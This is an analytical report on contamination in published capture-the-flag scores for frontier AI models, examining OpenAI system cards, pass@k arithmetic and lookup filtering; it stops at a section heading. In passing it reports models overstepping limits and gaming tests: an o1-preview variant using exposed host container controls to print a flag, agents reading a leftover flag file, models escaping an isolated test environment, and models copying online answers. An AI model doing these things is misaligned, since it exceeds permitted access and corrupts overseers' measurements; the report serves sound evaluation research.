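# Contamination caveats in frontier developers' reported capture-the-flag results

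## What a reported CTF score is and how contamination enters it

Capture the flag (CTF) is a type of computer security competition. In the format that most tests of AI models use, organisers build a website, program or encrypted file with a deliberate weakness and hide a secret string, the flag, behind it. Anyone who breaks the system can read the flag and submit it as proof. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues), which presents a collection of past challenges for testing language models, traces the contests to the 1993 DEF CON hacker convention. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes how universities and companies now use CTFs to train and recruit people.

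Suppose a challenge consists of a small online shop and one line of text: "The manager keeps a private note." The login page pastes whatever a visitor types into a database query. A solver who types a fragment of query code instead of a name can make the password check always pass. She logs in as the manager, opens the note, finds flag{never_trust_a_login_box} and submits it for points.

The shop belongs to the web category, where the solver attacks a server over a network. In reverse engineering, the solver gets a compiled program without its source code and must work out what it does, for instance which password it accepts. In binary exploitation (players call it "pwn"), the solver looks for an input that makes a running program misbehave, such as a name too long for the memory reserved for it. In cryptography, the solver gets an encrypted flag or access to a server that protects one, and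 the weakness is usually in how the designer used the cipher. Many collections also include forensics and miscellaneous categories.

A computer can grade a CTF challenge by comparing the submitted flag with the correct one, which is a large part of the format's appeal to AI researchers. The comparison doesn't show how the solver got the flag.

### Why developers report the scores

A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports o1's results on more than a hundred CTF challenges. The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and had 12 attempts per challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each. It solved 46% of the challenges that OpenAI classed as high-school level and 13% each of the collegiate and professional ones.

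Those percentages are pass@12 figures. Pass@k is the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts, also called rollouts, so pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. A model's pass@k is always at least as high as its pass@1, and a dozen attempts can turn a small chance of success into a good one. A model that scores 40% at pass@1 is therefore very different from one that scores 40% at pass@12. Pass@12 also gives a model the same credit for stumbling on a published flag in one rollout as for solving the challenge cleanly in all twelve.

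OpenAI uses these scores to judge how dangerous a model is. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which updates a 2023 version, describes how the company tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. According to the o1 card, certain test results serve as indicators, and when one reaches or nears a threshold, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the data and decides the risk level. The group rated o1's cyber risk as low. Under the rules at the time, a rating above medium after safety measures would have barred release.

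A year later the scores were much higher. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the framework's High level of cyber capability. A model at that level can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. OpenAI's evidence of rising capability included CTF scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, which Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) repeated. By August 2026 OpenAI was citing new results and expert assessments for its view that it could not rule out Critical, the level above High.

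OpenAI asked readers of the o1 card to treat its results as a lower bound, since better prompting, fine-tuning or longer rollouts might draw out more capability than the testers saw. But if a model solved a challenge because contamination had given it the answer, the score overstates what the model could do against new targets that nobody has written up, so it is no longer a lower bound on that ability.

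### How solutions become public

A challenge needs to stay secret only while its competition runs. Afterwards, organisers archive the files, and players post write-ups that explain how they solved the challenge and often include the flag. This is legitimate, and newcomers learn from the old solutions.

AI researchers' benchmarks come largely from this material. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from professional competitions, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in 2025 that many of them have write-ups online from competitors or organisers. Shao and colleagues released 200 challenges from New York University's 2017 to 2023 competitions as an open dataset, with each challenge's flag in a metadata file. Their software hides the flag from the model during a run, but anyone who collects web text for training can pick up the dataset.

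Macaulay and colleagues followed live competitions through the 2025–26 season and found that the web challenges that were still hard for AI did not resemble any with a published write-up. They report that these challenges become easier for AI once a write-up appears. This is the judgement of experienced players, not a measurement, but some researchers already act on the same concern. The team behind CHECKMATE, an automated hacking tool, left out HackTheBox challenges because so many write-ups for them are public, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of such tools. Cybench takes some of its 40 challenges from HackTheBox.

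Researchers also put public challenges into training data on purpose. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 658 challenges from an archive at pwn.college, Arizona State University's teaching site, and turned them into working environments where a model can practise. The challenges come from 50 competition events between 2011 and 2025. The team collected 8,361 write-ups, found matches for 150 of the challenges, and removed the flags from them. It then had language models attempt the challenges, with the matching write-ups as hints. It kept at most two runs per challenge that ended in a correct flag, removed the hints, and fine-tuned open models on the resulting 486 transcripts. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from 20.3% to 31.9% pass@1 across three CTF benchmarks.

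That gain is not in itself contamination. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that also appeared in the benchmarks, so as far as they could tell, the model had practised on different problems from the ones in the test. Contamination occurs when the test problems themselves are in the training data. OpenAI disclosed in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that this had happened with its collegiate challenges and a version of gpt-oss it had tuned for hacking, and it left that version off the collegiate chart. A developer that had unknowingly collected the same challenges in a web crawl would not have known to disclose it, and would have published the score.

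### Remembered answers and looked-up answers

Training-data contamination inflates a score because the challenge or its solution was in the model's training data, while lookup contamination does so because the model found the solution online during the test. CAISI counts lookup contamination as a form of "solution contamination", and Han, Mankikar and colleagues call it "search-time data contamination" in their paper of that name.

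Cutting the test machine off from the internet prevents online lookups but not training-data contamination, because training happens before the test and shapes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes a case from research on EnIGMA, a program that lets language models attempt CTF challenges. A model would sometimes write out a whole imaginary session at once, including the computer's replies to its commands, and produce file contents or even a memorised flag without interacting with the target.

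A model can benefit from having seen a challenge in training even if it did not memorise the flag. Some challenges generate a new flag each time they start, so a memorised flag fails, but a memorised method still works. CTF-Dojo reports that adding write-ups to the prompt, with the flags removed, raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217 out of 658, although fewer than a quarter of the challenges had a matching write-up. A write-up in the prompt probably helps more than one partly remembered from training, so this increase does not measure the effect of contamination. It does mean that changing or deleting the flag leaves most of the problem in place.

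Fresh challenges do not protect against lookups. CAISI points out that a model can find a solution even when the benchmark is newer than the model. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort the forms of contamination by the remedy each one defeats. They conclude that whoever publishes a score must vouch for whether the model acquired answers during the test, because this depends on the particular run and the benchmark's builders cannot vouch for it in advance.

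Disconnecting agents from the internet also has limits. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally left within their reach, which they could read without internet access. In July 2026, models being tested on a cyber benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts of that incident disagree on whether the models reached an answer key.

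Researchers have not settled how much of a typical score comes from contamination. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live competitions, whose challenges had no public solutions yet, and ran the same agents on 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Across three models and two agent programs, average pass@3 was 6.3% in the live competitions and 14.4% on the older challenges. Contamination would produce such a gap, but so would harder live challenges. Lee and colleagues could compare difficulty only through the weights that the site CTFtime assigns to whole competitions. The weights were broadly similar, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive. The models they tested (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are also well behind current models.

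*AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, instead found that models did no better, and tended to do worse, on the 85 of its 150 CTF challenges that had an official solution online. This is evidence against a large contamination effect, but the test is loose because challenges without an official solution may still have players' write-ups online, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

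Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined transcripts instead. They ran six recent models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks and checked whether a working attack preceded each flag a model recovered. One did for 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. The rest include flags that lay in plain view and answers that the model worked out in its reasoning, so they are not all contamination. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had derived 115 and recalled nine. Models thus seem to have rarely recited flags from memory in these runs. But a model that remembered a write-up and followed its steps would still be counted as solving the challenge genuinely, because a working attack would precede the flag.

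An outsider cannot calculate from a percentage how much of it reflects skill. The published report may still hold enough to judge the score by, and there are five questions to ask of it:

1. Where did the challenges come from? The answer should cover provenance in full: the source of each challenge, and whether anyone has ever published it or its solution.
2. How old are they relative to the training cutoff, the date after which material is absent from the model's training data? OpenAI gives June 2024 for GPT-4.1, for example, so every challenge in NYU CTF Bench predates it.
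3. Could the model look answers up during the test? If it had internet access, it matters whether anyone read the transcripts afterwards.
4. Did the developer test for memorization? A memorization check is any test of whether a model recalls a solution instead of working it out.
5. Is there a result on unseen challenges, meaning challenges that were unpublished, or newer than the model's training data, when the developer ran the test?

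## Identifying the challenges behind OpenAI's tiered scores

OpenAI sorts the CTF challenges in its tests into three difficulty tiers (high-school, collegiate and professional) and reports a separate score for each. It has done so since at least the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers its main chat model of that year. OpenAI published results for o1-preview and o1-mini, early models trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and for the finished o1 in December. It published a system card for their successors, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), released in July, describes a model that uses a browser and a terminal on a user's behalf. A month later OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download.

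The table compares these six cards. "Chart only" means OpenAI showed the scores as bars and did not print the numbers in the text.

| Models and date of card | Challenges | Attempts | Wording on source | Wording on age | Statement on contamination | High school / collegiate / professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 172 | 10 | "competitive hacking competitions" | None | None | 19 / 0 / 1% |
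| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | Over 100 | 12 | "competitive hacking competitions" | None | None, but a footnote mentions public solution guides | o1-preview, near-final: 26.7 / 0 / 2.5%; o1-preview, final: 43.0 / 0 / 7.3%; o1-mini: 28.7 / 0 / 3.9% |
| o1, December 2024 | Over 100 | 12 | "competitive hacking competitions" | None | None | o1: 46 / 13 / 13%; o1-preview: 50 / 25 / 16% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Over 100 | 12, from 16 rollouts | "publicly available" | None | Scores without browsing only, because a browsing model can look up answers | o3: 89 / 68 / 59%; o4-mini: 80 / 55 / 41% |
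| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Over 100, new set | 12, from 16 rollouts | "publicly available" | "more recent CTFs" | Focus on scores without browsing, to prevent lookups | Chart only |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Over 100 | 12, from 16 rollouts | "publicly available" | None | Collegiate challenges were in the training data of one test version | Chart only; no high-school score |

The last column shows that scores on the professional tier rose from 1% to 59% in about a year. The columns on source and age contain almost no information for judging how much of that increase reflects skill.

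The earliest models scored so low that contamination could have added little to their results. With ten attempts at each challenge, GPT-4o solved none of the collegiate challenges and 1% of the professional ones. The whole set had 172 challenges, so 1% of any tier is one or two at most, and published write-ups could have helped GPT-4o solve no more professional challenges than that. There is no comparable limit for o3, which solved more than half of the professional tier. Even for the early models, the limit is looser than it looks, because a poor test set-up can stop a model from using what it remembers as well as its skill. The collegiate score of o1-preview went from 0% to 25% after OpenAI changed its methods.

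### How a challenge gets its tier

OpenAI explained in April 2025 that an in-house cybersecurity expert assigns the tiers by judging what knowledge and skill each challenge requires. Every collegiate and professional challenge must also involve a non-trivial attack, meaning that the solver has to chain two or more exploitation steps and can't succeed just by copying a textbook example. The online shop with the vulnerable login page, described earlier, would fail both tests, since it takes one step and beginners' textbooks cover it. It might pass if the manager's account held no flag but allowed file uploads, and the solver then had to upload a file that ran code on the server.

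In 2024 OpenAI waived the non-trivial requirement for the high-school tier and noted that no risk evaluation used that set. By April 2025 most of its challenges met the requirement as well. In August OpenAI stopped reporting the tier because the challenges had become too easy to give a useful signal about risk.

Contamination matters most in the professional tier, which OpenAI's risk decisions rely on most. One reason OpenAI gave for keeping o3 and o4-mini below its High level was that neither had succeeded sufficiently on the professional challenges. o3 solved 59% of them, and the system card does not state what score would have sufficed. Contamination would not weaken that decision, because if o3 remembered some of the solutions, its real ability was lower than 59% suggests and further from the threshold. But contamination would make comparisons between models, and claims about how fast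 scores are rising, less reliable.

A tier label describes skill and doesn't necessarily show where the challenge came from. Under the 2025 wording, a professional-tier challenge could come from a student contest if the expert thought it hard enough, although the 2024 cards' phrase "high school, collegiate, and professional CTFs" sounds like three levels of competition. A reader searching for write-ups therefore could not use the tier to narrow down the events.

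The expert's judgement also rests on how a challenge is supposed to be solved, and models do not always solve it that way. GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini all did slightly better on the professional tier than on the collegiate one. In a September 2024 footnote, OpenAI explained this by saying that the professional set was much larger and its tasks more varied. Size alone would not raise the expected percentage, though it does make a score of exactly zero less likely. OpenAI added that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge called for an advanced form of Python reflection, in which a program inspects and manipulates its own parts while running. The model solved it with a simple technique, but the public solution guides show only the advanced one.

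This is the best evidence in the six cards that a model worked out a solution rather than recalling one, because a model following a remembered write-up would have used the advanced technique. But o1-preview solved only between 2.5% and 7.3% of the professional tier, and OpenAI described just one of those solutions. It did not report a similar check for o3, which solved many more challenges.

A version of o1-preview with no safety training got another flag without solving the intended puzzle. During OpenAI's test, the challenge's container, the isolated environment that ran the vulnerable software, had failed to start. The model scanned the network for the missing target and found that a misconfiguration had left the host machine's container controls open. It used them to start a new copy of the challenge with a command that printed the flag, which it then read in the logs. This took real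 ability, but not the kind the tier was meant to measure. OpenAI did not say whether the flag counted towards the score. It did not see this behaviour when it tested the finished o1.

### What the cards disclose about source and age

In 2024 OpenAI's selection rules required a working task environment and did not mention whether a challenge was public. The February 2025 card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, added the words "publicly available" and required a rough solution guide for each challenge. Testers need the files and server software to run a challenge, and they need to know that someone can solve it. But requiring both a working environment and a solution guide favours challenges that somebody archived carefully and explained, which are also the ones a web crawl is most likely to have collected.

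"Publicly available" describes the challenges but doesn't specify whether their solutions are public too. The later cards come closest to answering this in a remark about cybermax, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tuned for hacking. OpenAI trained cybermax to use a browser that filtered out any website containing write-ups or source code for the test challenges. OpenAI had to find those websites to build the filter, so it knew that solutions to at least some of its challenges were online. It could have counted those challenges, but it did not report a count in the card.

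None of the six cards names a competition in its description of the CTF test, and none gives the year of any challenge. This omission matters because anyone who knows an event's name can look up its date, compare that with the model's training cutoff and search for write-ups. Because the list of Cybench challenges is public, CAISI could report that many of them have solutions online, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for OpenAI's set.

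There is a case for keeping the list private. Once people know which challenges are in the test, they are more likely to discuss them as test items or include them in training collections, and a future model could search for the list itself. These risks would justify withholding the names, but not a breakdown by year or the share of challenges with a published solution, since neither figure would help anyone find an answer.

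OpenAI mentions the challenges' age only in the July 2025 card, where it wrote that the new set "incorporates more recent CTFs". This presumably means more recent than the old set, but OpenAI gives no dates for either set. A challenge from 2023 would be more recent than one from 2019, but both could be in the training data of every model in the table.

The cards give slightly more information about the training cutoff. An appendix to the gpt-oss card contains a sample prompt with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. If that date is right for the models that OpenAI tested, a challenge first used in a September 2024 contest would be new to them, unless a later stage of training had added it. That is possible, since OpenAI did add CTF challenges at a later stage for cybermax. A cutoff is useful only alongside the dates of the challenges, and no card reports the two together.

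OpenAI has also become less precise about the number of challenges. It tested GPT-4o on 172, in four categories. From o1-preview onwards, it added a miscellaneous category and gave the total only as more than a hundred. It has not given the size of each tier, except to say in 2024 that the professional set was much larger than the collegiate one. That makes it hard to tell how much a few remembered solutions could affect a score. If the collegiate tier held 20 challenges, for example, three remembered solutions could produce a score of 15%.

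### Why the scores do not form one series

The same model can have very different scores, as o1-preview shows. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that a near-final version scored 26.7% on the high-school tier, 0% on the collegiate and 2.5% on the professional, while the final version scored 43.0%, 0% and 7.3%. In December, OpenAI listed o1-preview at 50%, 25% and 16%. It said these results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of an updated evaluation methodology, but the professional score had more than doubled and the collegiate score had risen from 0% to 25%. The December card does not describe what changed in the methodology.

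Whether o1 appears to improve on o1-preview also depends on which o1-preview figures are used. On every tier, o1's scores (46%, 13% and 13%) are higher than o1-preview's September figures and lower than its December figures. OpenAI used the December figures, found o1 comparable or worse, and attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. Someone who compared o1's scores with the September card would have reported progress. That discrepancy could arise without any change in what the models had memorized or in the public write-ups.

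The number of attempts also changed. GPT-4o had 10 attempts with up to 30 rounds of tool use in each, while the o1 models had 12 attempts with up to 60 rounds. If a model solves a challenge in 5% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success is 40% in 10 attempts, 46% in 12 and 56% in 16. In April 2025, OpenAI attributed the higher scores of o3 and o4-mini to better use of tools and of long rollouts, so scores also depend partly on how long a test lets a model work.

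Starting in 2025, OpenAI ran 16 rollouts per challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". The usual way to estimate pass@12 from 16 rollouts is to average over every possible choice of 12. If c of the 16 succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(16 − c, 12) / C(16, 12), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. A single success then earns 75% of the credit for the challenge, and two successes earn 95%. But "best set" could also mean the 12 rollouts that went best. In that case, one success among the 16 earns full credit, so the figure is actually pass@16. The August 2025 card omits the phrase, with no indication of whether the method changed.

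The largest break in comparability came in July 2025, with a challenge set that OpenAI had rebuilt after releasing o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI added more recent challenges, balanced the challenge types across the tiers, and removed tasks that were trivial or did not test meaningful cyber skills. The remaining challenges all had environments that worked with OpenAI's own systems. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, and OpenAI warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. It reran o3 and o4-mini for comparison with ChatGPT agent, which scored slightly higher on the collegiate tier and slightly lower on the other two.

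"30–50% lower" must mean a proportion of the old score, at least at the upper end, because o4-mini scored only 41% on the professional tier and could not have dropped by 50 percentage points. A proportional drop of that size would take o3's score on the same tier from 59% to roughly 30–41% on the new set. This estimate is rough because OpenAI did not say how the drop varied between tiers.

Removing trivial tasks lowers a score by itself, so the drop doesn't measure how much contamination had inflated the old scores. Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 challenges, and 35 of those 60 are trivial. Without the trivial ones, it has solved 25 out of 65, or 38%. Its score has fallen by more than a third, which is within OpenAI's range, even though every remaining challenge is as old and as widely explained as before. The drop would be good evidence of contamination if the only change had been to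 replace old challenges with new ones of equal difficulty, because newer challenges have had less time to collect write-ups and some of them may postdate the models' training.

Recent challenges may also be harder. OpenAI called the new set "significantly harder" and said the update was meant to measure more realistically how models handle modern security challenges. Rebalancing the categories could raise or lower a model's scores, depending on which types of challenge it is good at. The published figure is therefore consistent with contamination causing some of the drop or almost none of it.

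OpenAI was well placed to separate these effects because it had results for o3 and o4-mini on both sets. It could have recalculated the old scores without the trivial tasks and published them next to the new ones. It would have been better to split the new set at each model's training cutoff and compare challenges of similar difficulty on either side. That comparison would still have depended on the expert's judgment of difficulty, but it would have given a far more direct estimate than the 30–50%.

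Anyone who misses the July change will misread the scores that came after it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* repeats OpenAI's December 2025 figures, which start with 27% for GPT-5, without naming a tier. Next to o3's 59% on the professional tier in April, GPT-5's 27% looks like a steep drop. But if the figure refers to the professional tier of the new set, it is just below the 30–41% that the July card implies for o3. Meanwhile, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest live competitions, ahead of 93% of the human field.

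The later reports also contain fewer tiers. OpenAI dropped the high-school scores in August 2025, and the card for GPT-5.2 gives only the professional tier. This simplification is reasonable for readers interested in risk, since the easier tiers had little left to measure, but it prevents them from comparing tiers to spot anomalies. A model that did much better on old, well-documented professional challenges than its collegiate score would predict might have memorized them.

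More recently, OpenAI has publicised results from tests closer to real attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target. CTFs may still appear in OpenAI's system cards, and dropping them would not end the contamination problem, because a public vulnerability can have a published exploit, just as an old challenge can have a write-up.

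### The biology test sets in the same cards

OpenAI has been much more explicit about contamination in its tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. One of these tests is a set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. In April 2025 OpenAI called the set "uncontaminated", explaining that it had created the questions in-house with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and had not published them. In December 2024 it had described what appears to be the same set without that label. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still used the label.

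OpenAI went further in the August 2025 card, adding a new, uncontaminated test of whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures. It made this change, among others, in response to outside experts it had asked to review its method for testing a maliciously tuned gpt-oss. For the test, called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used themselves. Anyone who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change at least several steps significantly. The scientists then added realistic mistakes and wrote three questions about each procedure. The test has 52 procedures, and 12 other PhD scientists took it to provide a human baseline.

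OpenAI could not have called the CTF challenges it used uncontaminated. The biology questions have that label because they had never been published, whereas public availability was a condition for including a CTF challenge from 2025.

OpenAI could have commissioned new challenges from CTF organisers, though, just as it commissioned laboratory procedures from biologists. Organisers write new challenges for every competition. OpenAI was also already building unpublished cyber tests of its own. The April 2025 card introduced cyber ranges, small simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. One of the first two scenarios involved only two machines. The model had to find a password in an unprotected file, use it to log in to the second machine, and exploit a flaw in a program running there with full privileges. In July OpenAI described this scenario as closer to a CTF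 than to a network exercise, and said that it had made the scenario easy on purpose.

By August there were five scenarios, including the two-machine one, and OpenAI reported that current models scored 0% on all of them without hints. In April, o3 had solved 59% of the professional CTF challenges. Contamination would produce roughly this pattern of success on public challenges and failure on an easy unpublished one. But one scenario is weak evidence, and the format may explain the failures, since a range gives the model a goal and a login key and leaves it to find the weaknesses, while a CTF challenge gives it a specific target. The scenario is also no longer unpublished, because OpenAI printed its full attack path in the April card, and later models could have been trained on it.

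Even without building a new set, OpenAI could have warned readers about the existing one. In April 2025 OpenAI defined contamination as a score inflated by answers that the model retrieves from the internet, and promised to note where it knew or suspected that a test was contaminated. It kept the promise for ProtocolQA, a biology test adapted from a published dataset of 108 questions. It acknowledged that online discussions of the benchmark still posed some risk, even if the model could not retrieve the answers directly. This risk is training-data contamination, which OpenAI's definition does not cover.

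The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to public CTF challenges, whose write-ups give complete solutions, not just discussions. Yet the CTF passage in that card covers only browsing. OpenAI left out the scores of models with internet access because they could look up answers, but did not mention what models might have learned from the same pages in training. Given the promise to flag suspected contamination, a reader could easily take this omission to mean that there was nothing to suspect.

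Unpublished questions also let testers leave the browser on. With browsing, o3's score on the Gryphon set rose by 7%, while o4-mini's did not change. Since the answers were not online, OpenAI could attribute the rise to research. A similar rise on public CTF challenges could come from research or from copying a write-up, and testers could tell which only by reading the transcripts. OpenAI discusses this problem at greater length in the deep research system card.

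## Measuring how much looked-up answers raise a score

Deep research runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI optimised for web browsing. OpenAI tested it on public CTF challenges whose solutions were partly online, so the model could look for them. OpenAI ran the challenges with and without browsing, then removed the rollouts in which the model had found help. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports the results.

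Before turning browsing off, OpenAI checked that every challenge remained solvable without it and downloaded any software packages that a solution needed. Otherwise, a lower offline score could have been due to a missing tool.

The table shows the results for the released version of the model. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Tier | Pass@12, no browsing | Pass@12, browsing | Pass@1, browsing | Pass@1, browsing, contaminated rollouts removed | Fall in pass@1, points | Fall in pass@1, relative |
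|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% | 3.8 | 6% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% | 17.8 | 31% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% | 11.9 | 40% |

The collegiate tier had the largest fall in percentage points. In relative terms the professional tier lost most, about two-fifths of its success rate.

Lookups also hid the difference in difficulty between tiers. With browsing, the model solved 92% of the high-school challenges and 91% of the collegiate ones. Without browsing, the two rates differed by 27 points. An unexpectedly small gap between tiers in a test with internet access is therefore some reason to suspect lookups, though the gap can also be small because a model has become good at both tiers.

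OpenAI wrote that it found "many" contaminated rollouts but did not give a count. The percentages imply a minimum, assuming OpenAI pooled all the rollouts in each tier. If a share f of the rollouts was contaminated and all of those succeeded, the overall success rate is f + (1 − f) × the success rate of the clean rollouts. Solving for f gives a minimum contaminated share of 9% in the high-school tier, 29% in the collegiate tier and 14% in the professional tier. The true shares were higher if some contaminated rollouts failed.

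### Why OpenAI switched to pass@1

OpenAI's headline scores are pass@12, but it reported the effect of removing contaminated rollouts only as pass@1, because removing them can leave too few to calculate pass@12. Each challenge had 16 rollouts, so removing five leaves 11. Pass@1 needs only one remaining rollout, but an estimate from one or two is very noisy, and a challenge whose rollouts were all contaminated has no estimate. OpenAI did not say how many challenges had no uncontaminated rollouts or how it treated them.

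As a result, nobody outside OpenAI knows how much lookups raised the scores that it compared with its risk thresholds. The effect on pass@12 can be much larger than on pass@1. If a model can't solve any of the challenges itself but finds the flag online in 10% of its rollouts on each challenge, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The effect on pass@12 can also be zero. If a model solves a challenge properly in six rollouts and copies the answer in the other six, removing the copies leaves its pass@12 on that challenge at 100%.

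The offline scores give a rough idea of how much looked-up answers raise the model's score. Turning browsing off lowered pass@12 by 10, 36 and 23 points on the three tiers, or 11%, 40% and 33% of the score with browsing. Those drops also include the loss of any legitimate help from the internet.

OpenAI could have better estimated how much looked-up answers raised the score by keeping all the rollouts and counting the contaminated ones as failures. Readers could then have compared the share of challenges with at least one clean solution with the published pass@12 figures. That share would have been somewhat too low, because the model would have had fewer than 12 clean attempts at some challenges.

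### Why OpenAI concluded that browsing added little skill

After OpenAI removed the contaminated rollouts, the model's pass@1 with browsing was within the margin of error of its pass@1 without browsing. If reading documentation and tutorials had made the model better at hacking, the clean rollouts with browsing should have succeeded more often than the offline ones. OpenAI concluded that contamination caused most of the gain from browsing.

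This comparison is the best part of the analysis because the offline runs are an independent check on the filtering. If OpenAI had missed many contaminated rollouts, the filtered score would probably have stayed well above the offline score.

But overlapping margins of error do not show that the two success rates are equal. OpenAI calculated its margins by resampling the model's attempts while holding the set of challenges fixed, which it acknowledged can understate the uncertainty in small datasets. The comparison could therefore miss a moderate benefit on some kinds of challenge. OpenAI was suitably cautious in writing that the model "may not be meaningfully improving" its abilities by browsing.

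As with the Gryphon questions, a higher score with browsing isn't enough to show contamination, because deep research also did better with browsing on an unpublished set of virology questions. On BioLP-Bench, a published biology test, browsing changed the released model's score by only 2%, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model wasn't finding the answers. CTF write-ups may be unusually easy to exploit because they often contain the exact string that the grader accepts.

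### Deciding what counts as a hint

A model that opens a write-up of the challenge and copies the flag has clearly not solved it. OpenAI also described cases that are harder to judge, such as a model that comes across part of a write-up, or the challenge's source code, without looking for the solution. OpenAI did not count a write-up of a different challenge as contamination.

Take the online shop with the vulnerable login page again. A model working on it might find any of these pages:

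- a tutorial on typing query code into login forms
- a write-up of another contest's shop with the same weakness
- the shop's source code in the organisers' archive
- a forum post in which a contestant complains that the login box was too easy.

Reading the tutorial is ordinary research, and OpenAI's rule allows the other contest's write-up, even if the write-up's method works unchanged. The forum post contains no code and no flag, but it reveals the most important step. The source code is harder to classify because many contests give it to players and others withhold it.

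OpenAI's general principle was to count information as contamination if it would not exist for a new, unpublished challenge. This sensible test settles most of these cases. Applying it still requires a judgment about each transcript, and OpenAI did not report who or what made those judgments, how often they were close, or whether two reviewers would have agreed.

CAISI has been more open about its own procedure. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several language models read each transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases with an average of at least 5. A cut-off of 7 could have lowered the count without any change in the tested models' behaviour. The reviewing models raised many false alarms on CTF challenges,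 where organisers hide flags in all sorts of places, until CAISI gave them the write-ups. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces a later joint paper with the UK's AI Security Institute on how to build such tools and check their accuracy.

### How discarding rollouts can bias the remaining score

Even if every label is right, the rollouts that remain after filtering may be unrepresentative. A model may search more when it gets stuck, which would concentrate lookups on hard challenges. Discarding the rollouts with lookups would then remove many attempts that would have failed without the lookup.

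In an invented example, a test has 10 easy and 10 hard challenges, with 10 rollouts at each. On the easy ones, the model never looks anything up and succeeds in 80 of the 100 rollouts. On each hard challenge, it succeeds unaided in one rollout, gets stuck and copies a write-up in six, and gets stuck and fails in three. Its unaided success rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%. The table shows what a tester would report under different rules.

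| Treatment of the 60 copied solutions | Calculation | Reported pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Discard them and pool the remaining rollouts | 90 / 140 | 64% |
| Discard them and average over challenges | (80% + 25%) / 2 | 52.5% |
| Count them as failures | 90 / 200 | 45% |

Discarding the rollouts with copied solutions lowers the score only from 75% to 64%, because the hard challenges now supply 40 of the 140 remaining rollouts instead of half. Averaging the success rates of the challenges restores the hard ones' weight. The result is still too high, because the model succeeded in one of the four remaining rollouts on each hard challenge, while its real success rate on them is one in ten.

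Counting copied solutions as failures gives the right score here only because the model searched after it got stuck. If it had searched at the start, out of habit, some of those rollouts would have succeeded without the search, and counting them as failures would have made the score too low. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare and scoring them as failures when it is common. That fits the example, since discarding two or three rollouts out of 200 would have barely changed the score.

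By the calculation above, the rollouts OpenAI discarded made up at least 29% of the collegiate tier if OpenAI pooled them. The clean figures of 39% and 17.7% could therefore be too high. This would not undermine OpenAI's conclusion about browsing, because this kind of bias makes browsing look more useful than it is. In the example, the offline score would be 45% and the filtered score 64%, but OpenAI found no such gap.

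The opposite bias would be a bigger problem for that conclusion. Popular challenges might have the most write-ups and also be the easiest, or a model might need to understand a weakness before it knows what to search for. Filtering would then remove rollouts that were likely to succeed anyway and could hide a real benefit from browsing. OpenAI could have checked for this by publishing each challenge's contamination rate next to the model's offline success rate on it.

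### How often CAISI found lookups

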